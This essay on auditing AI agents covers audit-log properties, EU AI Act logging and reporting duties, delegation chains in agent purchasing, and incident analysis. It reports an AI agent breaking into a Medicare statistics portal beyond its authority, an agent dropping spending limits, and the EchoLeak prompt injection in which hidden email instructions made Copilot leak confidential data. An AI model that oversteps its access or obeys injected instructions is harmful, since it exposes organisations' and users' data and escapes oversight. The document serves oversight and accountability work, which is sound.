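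| Part | Property | Example of a log that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | It lists a database call without the query or the result |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | It leaves out a first attempt that a filter blocked |
| ν | Policy checkability | A rule requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
| r | Responsibility attribution | It names the agent that made a call but not the agent that ordered it |
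| σ | Evidence integrity | An engineer can edit it unnoticed |

The paper gives ways to measure each property. Suppose a run contains 20 actions that fall under the shop's rules, and the log lists 18 of them. Its action coverage is 0.9. If reconstructing an action takes five fields and the log keeps two, its record fidelity is 0.4. The auditor would know that most of the actions happened but would know very little about them.

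Context matters in an audit trail because the same action can be innocent in one case and not in another. For example, an agent might send an email with a manager's approval. If the log omits that a filter had blocked an earlier version, the auditor can't tell whether the agent was trying to get around the filter. When a phase is missing from the log, the auditor also can't tell whether it never happened or the software didn't record it. Markers for the start and end of each phase would help, though Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

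Nian and colleagues allow a policy check to return "undecidable" as well as "comply" and "violate". Suppose a shop requires a person's approval for refunds above €100, but its log has no approval field. If its AI assistant issues 1,000 such refunds, all 1,000 are undecidable, however much else the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this formally and admit that it is "not a deep result", but it is useful because it means a company should write its rules before it chooses which fields to log. The method works only for rules that a program can check, which excludes rules such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

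A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These are security faults, not gaps in logging, so they are only indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit.

A program called Aegis intercepts an AI agent's tool calls. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, then writes a signed entry in a hash chain. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it records which agent made a call much better than it records the chain of delegation behind it.

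An auditor without logs can still identify which agent wrote which passage if each agent's text carries a faint statistical pattern tied to a secret key and the auditor has the keys. With four to six agents, this method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right one. In a harder test, which removed all agent identifiers, it named the right agent only 21.5–24.5% of the time, while random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time. Rival methods scored at most 4.2%, well below chance, so the measure may be stricter than a simple guess, but the result is still weak evidence of who wrote what.

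Nian and colleagues made all three tools themselves and acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of one system. They do show that recording tool calls properly takes very little time.

Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They define accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, which leaves out the forum and the consequences. A company that audited itself and told nobody could meet their definition but not Bovens's. The claim is also too strong, because a court could order the shop to compensate a customer for a broken promise without knowing which agent got the date wrong. Without a log, the court can judge the company as a whole, but nobody can tell which supplier, rule or employee has to change.

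### A purchase with four links

Suppose the shop also uses agents to buy supplies. Ana, who runs the warehouse, asks for 200 boxes and allows up to €300. The shop's own rule is that any order above €1,000 needs approval from the finance department. A planning agent from one software company turns her request into tasks and hands one of them to a buying agent from another company. The buying agent orders 5,000 boxes for €1,900, because the price per box is lower. A good record would contain this:

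| Link | Authority passed on | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to the shop's purchasing system | 200 boxes, at most €300 | Her login and her request |
| Shop to planning agent | Orders up to €1,000 without approval | The version of the rule in force |
| Planning agent to buying agent | Boxes at the lowest unit price | A task with no quantity and no spending limit |
| Buying agent to box supplier | The shop's payment card, with no limit | 5,000 boxes for €1,900, with no approval |

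The audit trail shows that the planning agent dropped both of Ana's limits and that the card allowed an order the shop's rule forbids. Ana is not at fault. The shop is accountable for the card, and it can ask the planning agent's maker to explain the handover.

Suppose that both agents work through one account called "purchasing", and the log records only that name. The planning agent's maker replies that its software never places orders, while the buying agent's maker replies that its software carried out a valid instruction with a valid card. Both statements may be true, but the shop can't test either of them, so neither maker has to defend its explanation.

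If a log names both agents but omits the permissions, the auditor can follow the order from Ana to the box supplier but can't tell who exceeded their authority, because Ana might have allowed €2,000. The question is undecidable by the terms of *Auditable Agents*. A manager in a hurry will probably start with Ana, because hers is the only human name in the chain.

The box supplier can get paid without the log, since the shop gave the agent its card. A rule can therefore make someone answerable even when the log doesn't establish who is responsible. The shop could use the same idea in its contracts, for example by making a software company bear the loss if it can't produce the instructions its agent received. Each software company would then have a reason to keep a record.

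Preventing the order would be better still. If each handover had carried Ana's identity and her limit, and no agent could raise a limit it received, the gateway would have refused to pay €1,900. This requires software from different makers to pass on the same fields. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how to capture a full chain across systems that lack a shared format.

### What European law requires

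The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some AI components of regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's delivery assistant would almost certainly not be one of them. The Act calls the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The duties that matter here, in the wording of 2024, are:

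| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and tells people when a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses helps to make decisions about them |
| 73 | The provider reports a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it |
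| 86 | A person whom such a decision seriously affects can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

In July 2026, a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that include Articles 12, 19 and 26, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. One stated reason is that the technical standards were late. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change the wording of these three articles.

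Articles 73 and 86 are in a different chapter. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list that chapter among the exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, says the Omnibus does not move the dates of duties it doesn't address. So the duties to report and explain formally began before the duty to keep the logs they would draw on. But they may have little effect until December 2027, because both concern high-risk systems and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define those systems.

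The Omnibus also leaves some systems outside the logging rules for longer. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling the same model without new obligations as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The European Commission can also limit how several articles, including 12 and 19, apply to AI in products whose own safety laws give equal protection. It must add the corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

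None of the five articles requires attention maps or any other account of what happened inside a network. Article 12 covers the logging of events, while Article 86 covers the part a system played in a decision. A bank could comply with Article 86 by telling an applicant that a credit model gave her a low score, that missed payments were the main factor, and that an employee then refused the loan. Before naming missed payments as the main factor, the bank should change that entry and run the model again to see how much the score changes.

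Article 25 is the closest the law comes to providing for internal access. As amended, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A company that rents a model for such a system could use this requirement to ask for tests on the original version, but the article doesn't list any tests.

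### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had a record of another intrusion for weeks before its staff noticed it. In June 2026 an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later released:

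| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
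| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |

The evidence was in OpenAI's files for 54 days before anyone read it. OpenAI then knew about it for another 29 days without telling the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

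Services Australia had its own logs. Its staff searched them after the email to check OpenAI's account of the breach, but had apparently seen no reason to look before then. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

By Bovens's definition, there was no accountability for this before September, because no forum outside OpenAI knew there was anything to ask about. An Australian parliamentary committee later became such a forum. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes its hearing of 6 October, at which Kwon apologised and called OpenAI's response "not good enough". OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The consequences so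 far are mostly informal, though the government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. It also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The released messages also made the government answerable. Officials had rated the incident low-impact, and the agency's head of information security wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. On 19 September a member of the minister's staff suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Expecting questions had some effect before anyone asked them, which fits Bovens's remark that accountability also works through anticipation.

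A duty to report would probably have shortened the delay. A 15-day limit like the one in Article 73 would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But that limit runs only from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so it would not have shortened the first 54 days, and it could even give a company a reason not to look for incidents. A law would also have to require regular searches, or count the time from when the company could reasonably have found the breach.

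A second difficulty is deciding what counts as an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the word for events that lead to harm, and calls events that could plausibly do so "hazards". An intrusion that exposed no patient's records might count only as a hazard. A duty to report only events that led to harm could therefore miss it, even though others could learn from it before anyone gets hurt.

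Regular searches are expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of old data. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Writing a log entry takes a few milliseconds, so a company can easily store more records than it can afford to read.

### What investigators need

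Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out what someone investigating an incident would need. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to the working conditions and the company behind it. For AI agents they look for three kinds of cause:

- system factors, such as training data, standing instructions or the software around the model
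- contextual factors, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a malicious web page
- cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice badly

By "cognitive" they mean faults that an observer can see in the agent's behaviour, and they don't assume that it has a human-like mind.

Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed and that the instructions came from the email, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two errors need different repairs. To tell which one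 occurred, an investigator would want the model's reasoning text (which may be incomplete) and the design of the filters, and Microsoft had published neither.

Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so they propose different levels of access:

| Who sees it | Material |
|---|---|
| Readers of the incident report | Redacted logs, the exact model version, settings such as temperature and seed, and a description of the tools |
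| Investigators, on request | Complete logs with times and reasoning text, training documents, change logs and the state of each tool |
| Investigators, if the incident is severe enough | The surrounding software, and access to the same version of the model |

An investigator could produce attention maps or try activation patching only at the last level. Both require rerunning the original model, so the company has to keep old versions of its models as well as its logs.

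### Objections to relying on logs

A company can keep logs mainly for show, recording whatever is easy, passing an inspection that checks only their format and never looking at the contents. Ezell and colleagues point out that when incident records stay inside a company, outsiders can't check its analysis, and the company has little incentive to share some of its findings. The Medicare case supports this worry, since a good record made no difference for almost two months.

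The usual safeguard against a staged audit is independent access, but how independent it is depends on the terms. OpenAI set the period that the Hugging Face investigators could examine and could make cuts to their report. An audit is much harder to stage when the auditor picks her own sample without warning. In an audit of a shop, for example, she could choose 50 purchases from its bank statements, which include any missing from its log, and ask for the full chain of records behind each one.

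Logs can also expose the people whose words they contain, and Nian and colleagues offer no tested way to keep complete records while complying with European privacy law. The levels of access described above reduce the number of people who see private text. Ezell and colleagues also propose that companies delete this text after a default period, with extensions for investigations and for risky uses such as financial decisions.

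One paper reports that in 2025 Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default and kept those linked to detected violations for up to two years. If OpenAI had kept its test runs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the evidence of the Medicare breach before its review found it. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have preserved that evidence, but OpenAI's wider review goes back to November 2025. Test runs usually contain less of the public's private text than customers' conversations do, so a company can keep them longer with less risk to privacy.

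A log can also shift blame to the nearest person. Suppose an agent sends the shop's finance officer 200 purchases to approve in an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each, and one of them is the order for 5,000 boxes. The log will contain her name and the time of her approval, but perhaps nothing about the manager who set the pace or the software company whose agent dropped the limit. Similarly, Article 12 of the AI Act sets minimum contents for the logs of systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. These include the people who verified a match but not those who configured the system.

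More complete records can correct this. The log should include what the officer saw on her screen, how long she had, how many requests she handled that day, and who decided that one click was enough. If the screen showed "boxes, €1,900" but left out Ana's limit of €300, the officer had no way to notice the mistake, and whoever designed the screen has more to explain than she does. But such a log also records how fast she works, which her employer could use against her. The shop would have to allow those fields to be used only in investigations, and someone other than her manager should control access to them.
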